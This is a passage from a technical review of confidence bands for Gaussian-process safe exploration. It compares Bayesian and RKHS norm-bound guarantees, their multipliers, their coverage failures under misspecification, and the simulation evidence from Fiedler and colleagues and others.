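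The four steps do not involve the safety function f. They use the Gaussian process only as a convenient way to average over g, and the noise part would be the same if f were zero everywhere. Chowdhury and Gopalan remark that the prior in their algorithms is only a design aid and is unrelated to the actual function or noise. The information gain is large when the tests probe many unrelated parts of the domain, since noise can then distort the estimate in many independent ways. With s = R = 0.1, B = 2 and δ = 0.05, 20 tests evenly spaced on [0, 1] give a multiplier of about 6.5 under the running kernel, while 20 tests spaced 6 apart give 11.9.

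The multiplier also has to grow with the number of tests. By the law of the iterated logarithm, an engineer who keeps testing one setting will, with probability one, eventually see an average at least three standard errors from the truth, and the same holds for any other fixed number of standard errors. For two gains and a Matérn kernel with α = 3/2, the upper bound on γ that Srinivas and colleagues proved grows like T^(2/3) ln T, so a multiplier built on it grows roughly like the cube root of the number of tests. The Bayesian multiplier grows only like the square root of the logarithm of that number.

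### Three generations of multipliers

Srinivas and colleagues proved the first such band for kernel methods, assuming the noise never exceeds a known size. If B bounds the norm itself rather than its square, their multiplier on σ is √(2B² + 300γ ln³(t/δ)), which is about 1,600 for B = 2, γ = 20, t = 100 and δ = 0.05. No function in the ball exceeds 2 in absolute value, so the band improves on that limit only where σ is below about 0.0012. With noise of standard deviation 0.1, getting σ that low takes about 6,600 tests of the same setting, and the multiplier grows further during those tests.

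Chowdhury and Gopalan replaced it with B + R√(2(γ + 1 + ln(1/δ))), which allows any sub-Gaussian noise and drops the cubed logarithm. Their multiplier can't be compared directly with the earlier ones, because their σ uses a regularisation of 1 + 2/T, where T is the planned number of tests, instead of the noise variance. This makes σ much larger near the data. With R = 0.1 and the values above, the multiplier is 2.7, compared with the Bayesian 6.26. But after one reading at x = 0 with T = 100, σ(0) is 0.71 instead of 0.10, and the half-width of the band there is 1.63. If the reading was 1, the lower edge at x = 0 is −1.1, and the rule with h = 0 would not permit repeating the test.

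Dividing f and all readings by R and using the kernel k/R² removes the discrepancy. The norm of the rescaled function is still at most B, the noise scale becomes 1, and in the original units the regularisation becomes R²(1 + 2/T), almost exactly the noise variance. The multiplier is then B + √(2(γ + 1 + ln(1/δ))), or 8.9.

What engineers now tend to use is the log-determinant form,

B + (R/s)·√(ln det(I + K/s²) + 2 ln(1/δ))

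which the four steps yield for any regularisation s². Teutsch and colleagues trace the usual version to a 2013 doctoral thesis by Abbasi-Yadkori and call it tighter than many related bounds. *On the Sublinear Regret of GP-UCB* (2023) points out that the thesis already contained essentially the inequality in step 3, and that central papers on the problem, Chowdhury and Gopalan's among them, did not cite it.

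| Multiplier | Noise | Regularisation | Value at B = 2, γ = 20, t = 100, δ = 0.05 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Srinivas and colleagues | bounded | bound on the noise, squared | 1,600 |
| Chowdhury and Gopalan | sub-Gaussian | 1 + 2/T | 2.7 for R = 0.1, with a different σ |
| Same, after rescaling | sub-Gaussian | R²(1 + 2/T) | 8.9 |
| Log-determinant form | sub-Gaussian | R² | 8.8 |

The last row uses the largest possible value of the log-determinant, 2γ = 40. In practice the log-determinant is usually smaller, and the engineer can compute it from the inputs actually tested, whereas γ requires a maximum over all possible inputs. Fiedler and colleagues made this the main point of their 2021 paper. The known bounds on γ are mostly asymptotic and give no usable number for a given experiment, so control engineers had been replacing the multiplier with a constant, which lost the guarantee. The multiplier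 can depend on the data because a controller needs the band only after the data have been collected.

Their theorem, however, omits the division by s and gives the multiplier as B + R√(ln det(K + λ̄I) + 2 ln(1/δ)), where λ̄ is the larger of 1 and the regularisation. The theorem still holds if the regularisation is at least 1, but it fails below 1. Suppose f is zero everywhere, B = 0, R = 0.1 and the regularisation is 0.01, and we take one reading. With δ = 0.05, the printed multiplier is 0.26 and the band at the tested input has half-width 0.026. The estimate there is the noise divided by 1.01, so the band misses the true value of 0 in about 80% of runs.

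The difference also affects the published numbers. For 50 readings with noise of standard deviation 0.5 and a squared-exponential kernel, Fiedler and colleagues report multipliers from 4.20 at δ = 0.1 to 4.88 at δ = 0.0001. If they set the regularisation to the noise variance, 0.25, the log-determinant form would give at least 6.4 at δ = 0.1.

### Tighter bounds and what they assume

All the multipliers so far apply the price of noise to σ(x), even far from the data, where σ is large because nobody has tested there and noise has almost no influence on the estimate. Teutsch and colleagues keep the two parts of the error separate. For sub-Gaussian noise their band is

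|f(x) − μ(x)| ≤ B·b(x) + c·R‖w(x)‖ + Δ

where c comes from a union bound over times and over a fine grid, and Δ is a small allowance for the gaps between grid points. The proof bounds the noise part at each grid point directly, and does without the Cauchy–Schwarz step that covers all x at once but widens the band. The next table gives half-widths after one reading at x = 0, with B = 2, R = 0.1 and δ = 0.05. For the last column, the domain is [−2, 2] and the grid distance 10⁻⁶.

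| Gain x | Log-determinant form | Chowdhury and Gopalan, T = 100 | Teutsch and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.52 | 1.63 | 0.64 |
| 0.5 | 2.52 | 1.80 | 1.49 |
| 1 | 4.19 | 2.08 | 1.97 |
| 2 | 5.21 | 2.28 | 2.07 |

Far from the data, the band of Teutsch and colleagues settles near ±2, the height bound that held before any test, while the log-determinant band is more than twice as wide. At the tested input, the Teutsch band is slightly the wider of the two. Its factor c grows only logarithmically, from 6.2 at the first test to 7.6 at the hundredth and 8.1 at the thousandth.

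Fiedler and colleagues had already proved a band with a separate noise term for inputs fixed in advance, but its factor on R‖w(x)‖ grows like the square root of the number of readings, from 3.2 for one reading to 11.9 for 100 and 33.4 for 1,000. In Teutsch and colleagues' simulations with up to 1,000 random inputs, their band was smaller in total than Abbasi-Yadkori's in every setting, and the margin widened as the input dimension rose from one to three. With few readings, the band by Fiedler and colleagues was up to 7.5% smaller than the one by Teutsch and colleagues.

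The improvement relies on the assumption that the inputs are deterministic, which Teutsch and colleagues note in a footnote as a difference from Abbasi-Yadkori and from Chowdhury and Gopalan. Their theorem covers all times, and they name safe Bayesian optimisation as a use for it. But a rule like SafeOpt picks inputs based on earlier readings, so the weights w(x) depend on the noise, and the martingale argument was developed to handle this dependence. Without an extension of the proof, the last column of the table applies only when the test inputs are fixed in advance. The theorem also assumes a closed, bounded domain and a kernel that does not change too abruptly, a condition that common kernels satisfy.

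It also covers noise that is not sub-Gaussian. One version needs only a limit on the variance, but its factor grows with the square root of the number of grid points rather than with its logarithm. In a simulated control task with chi-squared noise, this variance-only band did not certify a safe action in any of the test states. A version for sub-exponential noise, whose tails may be heavier than Gaussian but still shrink exponentially, certified a safe action in 71.6% of the test states after 1,000 readings.

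*Optimal kernel regression bounds under energy-bounded noise* (2025) replaces the probability over noise with a second norm bound. In the simplest case the squared noise terms add up to at most a known Γ². For any choice of s, this implies

|f(x) − μ(x)| ≤ σ(x)·√(B² + Γ²/s² − yᵀ(K + s²I)⁻¹y)

The formula extends the sharper exact band to noisy readings, and the data again reduce the budget. The paper picks the best s for each edge separately, so the band need not be symmetric about any one estimate. For a reading of 1 at x = 0 with an error of at most 0.2 and B = 2, the lower edge at x = 0.5 is −0.39 with s = 0.1 and −0.16 with s = 0.22. No valid band can have a lower edge above −0.16 there. The band holds with certainty, however the inputs are chosen. But random noise fits the assumption less well as the number of readings grows. For 100 Gaussian errors with standard deviation 0.1, Γ must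 be about 1.1 for the bound to hold 95% of the time, and the required Γ grows roughly as the square root of the number of readings.

*Generalized Kernelized Bandits* (2025) also uses martingales, so it allows each input to be chosen based on earlier observations. It starts from a version of Freedman's inequality, a tail bound for martingales that accounts for both the variance and the maximum size of each noise term. The limit on the variance can be random, as long as the past determines it. The resulting bound doesn't depend on the dimension of the function space, which is infinite here.

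### What the probability covers

In the martingale bands, the bound on the bias holds with certainty, so only the noise can make the band fail. For each fixed function in the ball, the probability of such a failure is at most δ.

For the machine with f(0) = 1 and f(0.5) = −0.4, the function fell outside the Bayesian band with multiplier 1.96 in more than 99.9% of repeated runs. Any function with those two values has norm at least 2.90. An engineer who sets B = 3 has a multiplier of 6.26 after one reading, and if the function's norm is at most 3, the band is guaranteed to contain it in at least 95% of repeated experiments. If the engineer sets B = 2, the guarantee doesn't apply, because the norm exceeds 2. The band would usually still contain the function here, because its half-width at x = 0.5 is 2.5, but the theorem doesn't limit how often it fails.

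## What happens when each band is used under the other assumption

An engineer may compute a band from a norm bound when the safety function is a prior draw, or use the Bayesian band when the function is fixed and lies in the norm ball. Neither theorem covers these cases, so the failure rates must be calculated separately.

### A norm band around a prior draw

If readings are exact, a draw's error at an untested input x is Gaussian with standard deviation σ(x). For B = 2, its magnitude exceeds Bσ(x) with probability 4.6%, however small σ(x) has become. A draw's standardised errors at successive tests are independent, so the chance of at least one error outside the band over 50 tests is about 90%. This holds whether the inputs are close together or far apart, and whether or not the rule used earlier readings to choose them. The chance over 50 tests falls to 13% with B = 3, and with B = 4 it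 is 6% over 1,000 tests.

Half of these misses are at the lower edge, the edge that matters for safety. If every test is at a point where the lower edge equals h, each is unsafe with probability 2.3%, and the chance of at least one unsafe test in 50 is 68%.

The sharper exact band, with multiplier √(B² − yᵀK⁻¹y), does worse when the norm bound is false because it relies on the bound more heavily. After n exact readings of a prior draw, the probability that yᵀK⁻¹y already exceeds B² or that the next value falls outside the band equals the probability that a chi-squared variable with n + 1 degrees of freedom exceeds B². For B = 2, this is 14% after one reading and 95% after nine.

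With noise, the log-determinant term makes the norm band much wider. For B = 2, δ = 0.05 and noise of standard deviation 0.1, the multiplier is 4.45 before the first test and 5.26 after one reading. At a given input, a draw lies more than 4.45 standard deviations from its mean with probability about one in 115,000. In a small problem, the norm band therefore contains nearly every draw.

The norm band sometimes carries a real guarantee for functions drawn from the prior. If the norm multiplier is at least as large as the Bayesian multiplier at every step, the norm band contains the Bayesian band, so it covers the function with at least the same probability over draws. This guarantee follows from the Bayesian theorem and requires the prior to be correct. The norm theorem supplies only the multiplier.

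The frequentist band can also be too narrow for a prior draw, because its width depends on the log-determinant, which measures how far noise can distort the estimate and does not grow with the number of places where a draw could be extreme. Before the first test, the band is ±4.45 on any domain. By Rice's formula, a draw from the running kernel has a 1.6% chance of leaving that band on a domain of length 1,000 and an 80% chance on one of length 100,000. A function of norm at most 2 never leaves ±2, so the frequentist guarantee is the same on both domains.

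Coverage of draws also depends on whether the problem is rescaled by R, which doesn't affect the 95% frequentist guarantee for fixed functions of norm at most 2. For B = 2 and R = 0.1, the published multiplier of Chowdhury and Gopalan, with its regularisation of 1 + 2/T, gives a starting band of ±2.28. A draw leaves that band with probability of about 7% on an interval of length 2, and almost surely on one of length 1,000. After rescaling by R, the same theorem gives a starting band of ±4.83, which a draw on the short interval practically never leaves.

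### The Bayesian band around one function

The norm ball has prior probability zero, so the Bayesian theorem would still hold if the band failed for every function in it. With finitely many noisy readings, the failure rate changes only slightly when f changes slightly. Since RKHS functions come arbitrarily close both to prior draws that the band usually contains and to draws that it usually misses, the band usually contains some RKHS functions and usually misses others.

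A band built from one measurement at x = 0 with a multiplier of 1.96 shows the range of outcomes. At x = 0.5, it fails for 5% of prior draws. Among functions of a given norm, the hardest to cover is almost zero at x = 0 and as large as the norm allows at x = 0.5.

| Norm of f | Share of repeated experiments in which the band misses the hardest f(0.5) |
|---|---|
| 1 | below 0.00001% |
| 1.5 | 0.4% |
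| 2 | 51% |
| 2.5 | 99.7% |
| 3 | above 99.999% |

Functions of norm 1 or less, including the zero function, almost never fall outside the band, so their failure rate is far below the 5% average.

If the inputs are fixed in advance and the noise is Gaussian with the variance in the model, a small correction to the Bayesian multiplier β makes it valid for the whole ball. The bias is still at most B·b(x). The union bound behind the Bayesian multiplier applies equally to the noise part, so with probability at least 1 − δ the noise part is at most β·s‖w(x)‖ at all inputs and times. Since b² + s²‖w‖² = σ², the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality gives

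|f(x) − μ(x)| ≤ B·b(x) + β·s‖w(x)‖ ≤ σ(x)·√(B² + β²)

For 1,000 inputs, t = 100 and δ = 0.05, the Bayesian multiplier is 6.26. The corrected multiplier is 6.57 for B = 2 and 11.8 for B = 10. So when the norm is modest and the inputs are fixed, the two readings give nearly the same band.

### Coverage as the data accumulate

In 1993 Cox reported that the probability of a Bayesian error region containing a fixed function can go to zero as the number of measurements grows. Knapik, van der Vaart and van Zanten found in *Bayesian inverse problems with Gaussian priors* (2011) that this happens when the prior is too smooth for the function.

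They write the function as a list of coefficients in a fixed basis and observe each coefficient with independent Gaussian noise of variance 1/n. They also treat indirect measurements, which shrink the later coefficients before the noise is added. The prior gives coefficient i the variance i^(−1−2α), so draws have every Sobolev order below α, and the RKHS consists of the functions of order α + 1/2. The table shows the limiting coverage of two Bayesian regions when the true function has order ρ. One region contains all functions within a set root-mean-square distance of the estimate, and the other is an interval for one linear quantity, such as the function's value at a point.

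| Order of the true function | 95% region around the estimate | 95% interval for one value |
|---|---|---|
| ρ < α | 0 for some functions | 0 for some functions |
| ρ = α | 1 for each function, not uniformly | 0 for some functions |
| α < ρ < α + 1/2 | 1, uniformly | 0 for some functions |
| ρ = α + 1/2 (the RKHS) | 1, uniformly | at least 95% for each function, not uniformly |
| ρ > α + 1/2 | 1, uniformly | at least 95%, uniformly |

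"Uniformly" means that one sample size works for all functions of order ρ with Sobolev norm at most 1. The zeros in the table come from bias. With α = 1 and a true function of order 1/2, the squared bias can shrink as slowly as n^(−1/3) while the posterior variance shrinks like n^(−2/3), so the band can narrow faster than the estimate improves. For a function of order 2, the squared bias shrinks like n^(−4/3) and soon stops mattering. A zero applies to some functions in the class, not all. Prior draws also have order below α, yet the Bayesian band contains 95% of them on average at every n.

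The frequentist reading of safe exploration concerns the values of RKHS functions at single inputs, which is the borderline entry in the table. The band eventually reaches 95% coverage for each fixed function in the RKHS, but no sample size is enough for every function in the ball, as a single coefficient shows. The data determine coefficient i well when n is much larger than i^(1+2α), and hardly at all when n is much smaller. When the two are equal and the function's whole norm B is in that coefficient, the estimate has a bias of B/(2√n) and a standard deviation of 1/(2√n), while the half-width of the 95% interval is 1.39/√n. For B = 3, the interval then misses the coefficient in 59% of repeated experiments. With α = 1, this critical coefficient is the tenth at n = 1,000 and the hundredth at n = 1,000,000, so the hardest function to cover changes as the data accumulate, but there is one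 at every n.

These results assume that the engineer chose α before seeing the data. Szabó, van der Vaart and van Zanten (2013), in *Frequentist coverage of adaptive nonparametric Bayesian credible sets*, choose it from the data instead. They widen the resulting region by a constant factor and prove that its coverage tends to 1 uniformly over functions with a "polished tail", meaning that the squared coefficients from any large index N onwards add up to at most a fixed multiple of those between N and ρ′N, for some fixed ρ′. This excludes functions whose coefficients almost vanish over a long stretch and then grow again. With limited data such a function looks smooth, so the fit selects a smooth prior and the region becomes too small. *Discussion of "Frequentist coverage of adaptive nonparametric Bayesian credible sets"* (2015) points out that some such restriction is unavoidable, because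 no method can give uniform coverage while adapting fully to unknown smoothness.

Almost every prior draw has a polished tail, so someone who believes the prior should also believe that the function satisfies this condition. But the index N from which the condition holds differs between draws, and we cannot determine it for a particular machine from finite data. *Asymptotic frequentist coverage properties of Bayesian credible sets for sieve priors* (2016) requires a generalised polished-tail condition for another family of priors.

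Measuring every coefficient equally well is an idealisation, but *Bayesian inverse problems with partial observations* (2018) also finds, for discrete observations, that priors that are too smooth have "disastrous" coverage and rougher ones have coverage 1. None of these papers covers the case where earlier noise influences where the next measurement is taken.

### Inputs chosen from earlier readings

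For fixed inputs, replacing β with √(B² + β²) was enough. For inputs chosen using earlier readings, the martingale bands include a much larger correction, √γ, and Vakili, Scarlett and Javidi asked in 2021 whether a better proof could avoid it. Lattimore showed in 2023 that it is unavoidable when measurements arrive in continuous time, but his construction uses a domain that grows with n, and the error he bounds is not the error at any input. He left open the ordinary case of separate measurements.

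*Tight Sequential Confidence Intervals for Online Kernel Regression* (Hu and Simchi-Levi, 2026) settles that case for one family of kernels. Each input has two coordinates, a between −1 and 1 and b between 0 and 2π. The kernel is aa′ plus a periodic kernel in b whose eigenvalues shrink like i^(−2q), where q > 1/2. The safety function is f = −Ba, which has norm B. The test rule visits a set of equally spaced values of b 20 times. To choose a, it adds Ba to each earlier reading y, which gives the exact noise in that reading, and then picks a so that past noise pushes the estimated slope in one direction.

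The error at the point a = 1, b = 0, chosen before any data are seen, is then at least a constant times (B + (R/s)√γ)·σ with probability at least 6/11, once n is large enough. The multiplier must therefore grow like n^(1/(4q)). For q = 1, 10,000 times as many readings require a multiplier ten times as large. The log-determinant multiplier grows at the same rate, so no proof can improve it by more than a constant factor for this kernel.

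The Bayesian guarantee covers the same rule, because the rule uses only earlier readings and the constant B. If f were drawn from the prior with this kernel and the noise had the variance in the model, the band with multiplier 1.96 would contain f at the chosen point in 95% of cases at every n. For the function −Ba, a band with any constant multiplier eventually fails in more than half of runs. A draw has slope −B with probability zero, so this failure doesn't affect the Bayesian average.

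The result shows that the two guarantees can require very different bands, but we can conclude little from it about any particular safe-exploration rule. The constructed rule is the worst possible one for this function, whereas SafeOpt does not try to push the estimate in a chosen direction. Hu and Simchi-Levi leave open whether the same growth is necessary for a Matérn or squared-exponential kernel alone.

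### What the fitted kernel scale reveals

Engineers often multiply the kernel by a factor c² and choose c to make the readings most probable. For n exact readings the best choice is

ĉ² = yᵀK⁻¹y / n

If f is a draw from the prior with kernel k, the numerator of ĉ² has a chi-squared distribution with mean n, so ĉ² tends to 1 as n grows. If f is in the RKHS, the numerator is the squared norm of the smallest-norm function that fits the data. This cannot exceed ‖f‖², so ĉ² is at most ‖f‖²/n and tends to 0. With enough exact readings, the fitted scale ĉ² therefore shows which assumption fits better.

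It also makes the band narrower. Under the kernel ĉ²k, the posterior mean is unchanged and the standard deviation becomes ĉσ. For example, suppose the kernel is the Brownian-motion kernel and f(x) = x^0.6, which has norm 1.34, with n exact readings at equal spacing on [0, 1]. The error is largest halfway between 0 and the first reading. The table compares this error with the half-width of a band with multiplier 1.96.

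| Readings | Fitted ĉ | Error ÷ half-width, c = 1 | Error ÷ half-width, fitted ĉ |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.36 | 0.13 | 0.36 |
| 100 | 0.12 | 0.10 | 0.85 |
| 1,000 | 0.040 | 0.08 | 2.0 |
| 10,000 | 0.013 | 0.06 | 5.0 |

The band with c = 1 easily contains the function at every n. By 1,000 readings the fitted band no longer contains it, and at 10,000 the error is five times the half-width. For any function in the RKHS, the exact error is at most σ√(‖f‖² − yᵀK⁻¹y), while the fitted half-width is 1.96·σ√(yᵀK⁻¹y/n). The ratio of error to half-width can therefore grow no faster than √n. Karvonen, Wynne and colleagues analysed this for exact data and Sobolev kernels such as the Matérn family in *Maximum likelihood estimation and uncertainty quantification for Gaussian process approximation of deterministic functions* (2020). They concluded that, at worst, a model with a fitted scale becomes overconfident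 slowly, however much the smoothness of f differs from the smoothness the kernel implies.

Fitting the scale also changes the meaning of a norm bound. The norm of f under the kernel ĉ²k is ‖f‖/ĉ, which is at least √n because ĉ is at most ‖f‖/√n. After 100 exact readings, every function in the RKHS that is nonzero at one or more tested inputs has a rescaled norm of at least 10. If an engineer refits the scale and keeps B = 2, the assumed bound is false for all of these functions.

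Noise makes this difference hard to detect, as it does the growth of a draw's norm. For 20 tests evenly spaced on [0, 1] under the running kernel with s = 0.1, the corresponding quantity yᵀ(K + s²I)⁻¹y averages 20 over draws (standard deviation 6.3) and about 17 for the zero function.

### Experiments with functions of known norm

In the first of two sets of experiments, Fiedler and colleagues in 2021 generated 50 random functions on [−1, 1] and produced 10,000 data sets for each. Every data set had 50 uniformly chosen inputs and Gaussian noise of standard deviation 0.5. They then checked on a grid of 1,000 points whether the norm band contained the whole function. It did in every run, both with the correct kernel and when the functions had length scale 0.5 but the model used 0.2.

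The opposite mistake broke the band. With functions of length scale 0.2 and a model with 0.5, some functions left the band more often than δ allows:

| δ | Functions out of 50 with too many violations |
|---|---|
| 0.1 | 2 |
| 0.01 | 6 |
| 0.001 | 12 |
| 0.0001 | 13 |

At δ = 0.0001, two violations in 10,000 runs exceed the allowed rate. The direction of the effect agrees with the coverage theorems, because functions with a shorter length scale are rougher than the model's length scale implies. The failures appeared when the team built the functions by summing orthonormal basis functions with random coefficients, but when the team summed kernel slices at random centres, no function left the band too often. A frequentist guarantee has to hold for every function in the ball, so a test on functions that are easy to cover can make a faulty band look sound.

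In 2024, Fiedler and colleagues tested the constant multiplier 2 that many implementations use. They built 100 functions of norm 10 on [0, 1] from the basis functions of a squared-exponential kernel with length scale 0.14. For each function they drew 10,000 data sets of 100 random inputs, with noise of standard deviation 0.1, and gave the model the correct kernel and noise variance. A function left the band in an average of 2,727 of its 10,000 runs, with a standard deviation of 3,882 across the 100 functions.

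If each function either always or never left its band, a mean of 2,727 would imply a standard deviation of about 4,450. The observed standard deviation is close to this, so the band must have failed nearly always for some functions and hardly ever for many others. The average failure rate alone does not show that the norm assumption matters, because the band would also miss prior draws in well over 5% of runs. A multiplier of 2 is meant for a single input, and the team checked the whole interval.

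They then ran SafeOpt itself 10,000 times on one function of norm 10, with a correct slope limit and a random safe starting point in each run.

| Multiplier | Runs with at least one unsafe test |
|---|---|
| Constant 2 | 2,862 |
| Log-determinant form, B = 10, δ = 0.01 | 0 |
| Log-determinant form, B = 2.5, δ = 0.01 | 1,338 |

The team chose this function because it produced many violations, so 29% is not a typical failure rate. It is still a fair test of a guarantee that covers every function in the ball, since one counterexample refutes such a guarantee. With the understated bound B = 2.5, a quarter of the true norm, 13% of runs were unsafe, although the engineer had asked for at most 1%. With δ = 0.01, the multiplier in those runs was at least 2.5 + √(2 ln 100) = 5.5. Under the prior, an error of 5.5 standard deviations at a given input has a probability of about 3 in 100 million. The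 function was not a plausible draw from the prior, and an engineer who relied on the prior to judge 5.5 cautious would have been badly misled.

These are simulations from 2021 and 2024 on one-dimensional functions. The 2025 summary by Fiedler and colleagues reprints the 2024 results without replicating them.

### Where the two readings agree

The table uses the running kernel unless it names another. The noise has standard deviation s = 0.1, and δ = 0.05. The Bayesian multiplier is for 1,000 candidate inputs, and the norm multiplier is the log-determinant form with B = 2.

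| Condition | The readings nearly agree | The readings diverge |
|---|---|---|
| Amount of data | After one reading, the multipliers are 4.9 (Bayesian) and 5.3 (norm). | After 1,000 tests spaced 6 apart, they are 7.0 and 70. |
| Noise level | With s = 1 and 20 tests on [0, 1], they are 5.7 and 5.2, and the data can't tell a draw from an RKHS function. | With exact readings, Bσ with B = 2 misses a draw at 4.6% of tests, and the fitted scale shrinks to 0 for an RKHS function. |
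| Domain size | For 20 tests on [0, 1], they are 5.7 and 6.5. | For 20 tests spaced 6 apart, they are 5.7 and 11.9. On a very long domain, draws leave the norm band before the first test. |
| Kernel smoothness | With a squared-exponential kernel on a short interval, a draw is very close to an RKHS function of moderate norm. | With a rough kernel, only RKHS functions of large norm come close to a draw. With any kernel, the Bayesian band can miss functions rougher than the kernel expects. |
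| Choice of inputs | With inputs fixed in advance, the norm bound B = 2 raises the Bayesian multiplier from 6.26 to 6.57 at t = 100. | With inputs chosen from earlier readings, the kernel of Hu and Simchi-Levi with q = 1 needs a norm multiplier that grows like the fourth root of n, while 1.96 at their fixed point suffices for draws at every n. |

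## Guarantees for functions near the norm ball or under a wrong prior

The two assumptions are incompatible only if both use the same kernel and the function must lie exactly in the norm ball. An engineer can avoid the conflict by measuring the draw's norm with a rougher kernel, letting the function lie slightly outside the ball, or using the prior for the calculations without assuming it is true. Each option requires wider confidence bounds, a lower probability that the guarantee holds, or a further assumption.

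### A norm bound from a rougher kernel

For one gain on an interval of length T, draws from a Matérn prior with α = 5/2, length scale 1 and variance 1 have every Sobolev order below 5/2. The RKHS of the Matérn kernel with α = 3/2 has order 2 here, so it contains the draws with probability one, and each draw has a finite norm in this larger space. The norm varies from draw to draw, and a number that it rarely exceeds can serve as B.

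*Reproducing kernel Hilbert spaces of Gaussian priors* (2008) proves that the expansion of a draw in any orthonormal basis h₁, h₂, … of the prior's own RKHS also converges in the norm of the larger space. The draw's expected squared norm in that space is then Σᵢ ‖hᵢ‖², where ‖·‖ is the rougher kernel's RKHS norm. For this pair of kernels, the explicit formula for the α = 3/2 norm, which has terms for f(0), f′(0) and an integral over the interval, gives the same number without a sum.

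Under the prior, F, F′ and F″ at any point have variances 1, 5/3 and 25, and the covariance of F and F″ is −5/3. The integrand (F″ + 3.46 F′ + 3F)² therefore has mean 25 + 20 + 9 − 10 = 44, and

E‖F‖² = 1 + 5/9 + 44T/20.8 ≈ 1.56 + 2.12T

On the interval [−1, 1], T is 2 and the expected squared norm is 5.79, so the average norm is at most 2.41. The Borell–TIS inequality, which Lederer and colleagues applied to the maximum of a draw's slope, also bounds the upper tail of a norm:

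P(‖F‖ > 2.41 + u) ≤ exp(−u²/(2τ²))

Here τ is the largest rough-kernel norm of any function whose norm under the prior's kernel is 1. Comparing the Fourier transforms of the two kernels shows that τ is at most 1.03. This gives B = 4.9 for a failure probability of 5% and B = 5.2 for 2.5%. The inequality is conservative, since a chi-squared approximation with the right mean and variance puts the actual 95% point near 3.3.

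A safe-exploration rule can now compute μ and σ with the rougher kernel and use the log-determinant multiplier with B = 5.2 and δ = 0.025. At least 97.5% of draws meet the norm bound, and for each of these the band fails in at most 2.5% of repeated experiments. The total failure probability over draws and noise is therefore at most 5%, the same as under the Bayesian guarantee. However, at most 2.5% of machines can have a band that nearly always fails, compared with up to 5% under the Bayesian guarantee.

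The converted band is wider than the Bayesian band, so it certifies a smaller interval of gains. Suppose h = 0, the noise has standard deviation 0.1, and one test at x = 0 returns 1. With 1,000 candidate gains, the Bayesian band under the α = 5/2 prior certifies gains up to 0.14 away. The converted band has a multiplier of 8.7 and certifies gains up to 0.03 away. If the chi-squared approximation is right, the 97.5% point of the norm is about 3.5, and using that value would certify gains up to 0.06 away. An engineer who trusts the prior gives up more than half of the certified interval for a guarantee that holds machine by machine.

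B also grows with the domain. On an interval 100 length scales long, the same inequality gives B = 17. The rough kernel implies a slope limit of 1.73B, which is 9 for the short interval, although a draw's slope has a standard deviation of only 1.3.

The engineer can choose another rougher kernel, as long as the Sobolev order of its RKHS stays between 1/2 and 5/2. The expected norm tends to infinity as the order approaches 5/2, and the kernel becomes so rough near 1/2 that σ falls very little between tested points.

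For the Matérn prior with α = 1/2 and one gain, changing the kernel cannot help, because no RKHS contains the prior's draws. Steinwart locates the boundary with fractional Brownian motion, whose change over an interval of length l has variance l^(2H). Some RKHS contains its draws if and only if H exceeds 1/2. Ordinary Brownian motion has H = 1/2, so no RKHS contains its draws.

### Draws within a small distance of the ball

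Draws that lie in no RKHS still come close to functions of finite norm, and Borell's inequality says how large that norm has to be. Let p be the prior probability that the whole draw stays within ε of zero, and let Φ be the standard normal distribution function. Then

P(F is within ε of some function of norm at most M) ≥ Φ(Φ⁻¹(p) + M)

"Within ε" means at every input, and the norm is that of the prior's own kernel.

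The inequality holds because, among all sets of a given Gaussian probability, a half-space gains the least probability when enlarged by a given distance. The draws that stay within ε of zero form a set A of probability p. Adding an RKHS function to a draw shifts the draw's coefficients Zᵢ by a distance equal to the function's norm, so adding every function of norm at most M enlarges A by a distance M in the space of coefficients. The half-space where Z₁ ≤ Φ⁻¹(p) also has probability p, and enlarging it by M raises its probability to Φ(Φ⁻¹(p) + M). The enlarged A therefore has at least that probability.

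Suppose p is 0.000001. Then Φ⁻¹(p) = −4.75, and a probability of 95% requires Φ⁻¹(p) + M = 1.645, so M is about 6.4. This norm is modest for a one-in-a-million event because |Φ⁻¹(p)| grows only like the square root of ln(1/p).

For a given p, the smallest possible ε depends on the kernel. For Brownian motion on [0, 1], p = 0.000001 corresponds to ε = 0.296. M rises to 17 at ε = 0.1 and to 159 at ε = 0.01. The norm is much smaller for the squared-exponential kernel used as the running example. Truncating its expansion after six terms shows directly that, on [−1, 1], at least 95% of draws lie within 0.1 of a function of norm at most 3.8.

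Kanagawa and colleagues describe assuming that the unknown function is a prior draw as assuming that RKHS functions approximate it well. Borell's inequality quantifies this approximation. *Rates of contraction of posterior distributions based on Gaussian process priors* (2008) uses the inequality to study how fast the posterior concentrates on the truth, letting ε shrink and M grow as measurements accumulate. A safety certificate instead needs a band for fixed ε and M.

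### A band for functions outside the ball

Bogunovic and Krause (2021), in *Misspecified Gaussian Process Bandit Optimization*, assume that the true function f differs by at most ε at every input from some function g with RKHS norm at most B. They make no assumption about how f was generated, and f itself may have infinite RKHS norm.

Each reading is then g(xᵢ) + mᵢ + εᵢ, where the misfit mᵢ = f(xᵢ) − g(xᵢ) lies between −ε and ε and εᵢ is the noise. If the misfits were zero, the frequentist band with multiplier β would contain g. They move the estimate at x by Σᵢ wᵢ(x)mᵢ. By the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality this is at most ‖w(x)‖ times the length of the list of misfits, which is at most ε√t after t readings. Since σ² = b² + s²‖w‖², the weights satisfy ‖w(x)‖ ≤ σ(x)/s. The band for g gains ε√t/s in its multiplier, and f can lie a further ε away from g, so with probability at least 1 − δ, at all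 inputs and times,

|f(x) − μ(x)| ≤ (β + ε√t/s)·σ(x) + ε

The inputs may depend on earlier readings, because β already allows for that and the misfit term holds with certainty.

When ε equals the noise standard deviation, the added multiplier is 1 after one reading, 10 after 100 and 100 after 10,000. This does no harm at a setting the engineer tests repeatedly, because σ shrinks like s/√t there and the added width stays near ε. At nearby settings σ stops shrinking, so the band widens as data accumulate. Suppose the engineer ran all 100 tests at x = 0 under the running kernel and the readings averaged 1, with s = ε = 0.1, B = 3.8 and δ = 0.05. The table gives the lower edge of the band at x = 0.1.

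| Allowance for the misfit | Lower edge at x = 0.1 |
|---|---|
| None, as if f were in the ball | 0.22 |
| Bogunovic and Krause: ε√t/s in the multiplier, plus ε | −0.88 |
| ε·Σᵢ\|wᵢ(x)\|, plus ε | 0.02 |

The last row uses the weights themselves. Misfits between −ε and ε can move the estimate by at most ε times the sum of the absolute weights, which the engineer can compute. Here that sum is 0.995, so the misfit moves the estimate by at most 0.0995, a tenth of what the general formula allows. With h = 0, the rule would permit a test at 0.1 using this band but not using the general one. The √t growth in the general formula therefore comes partly from the way the bound is proved.

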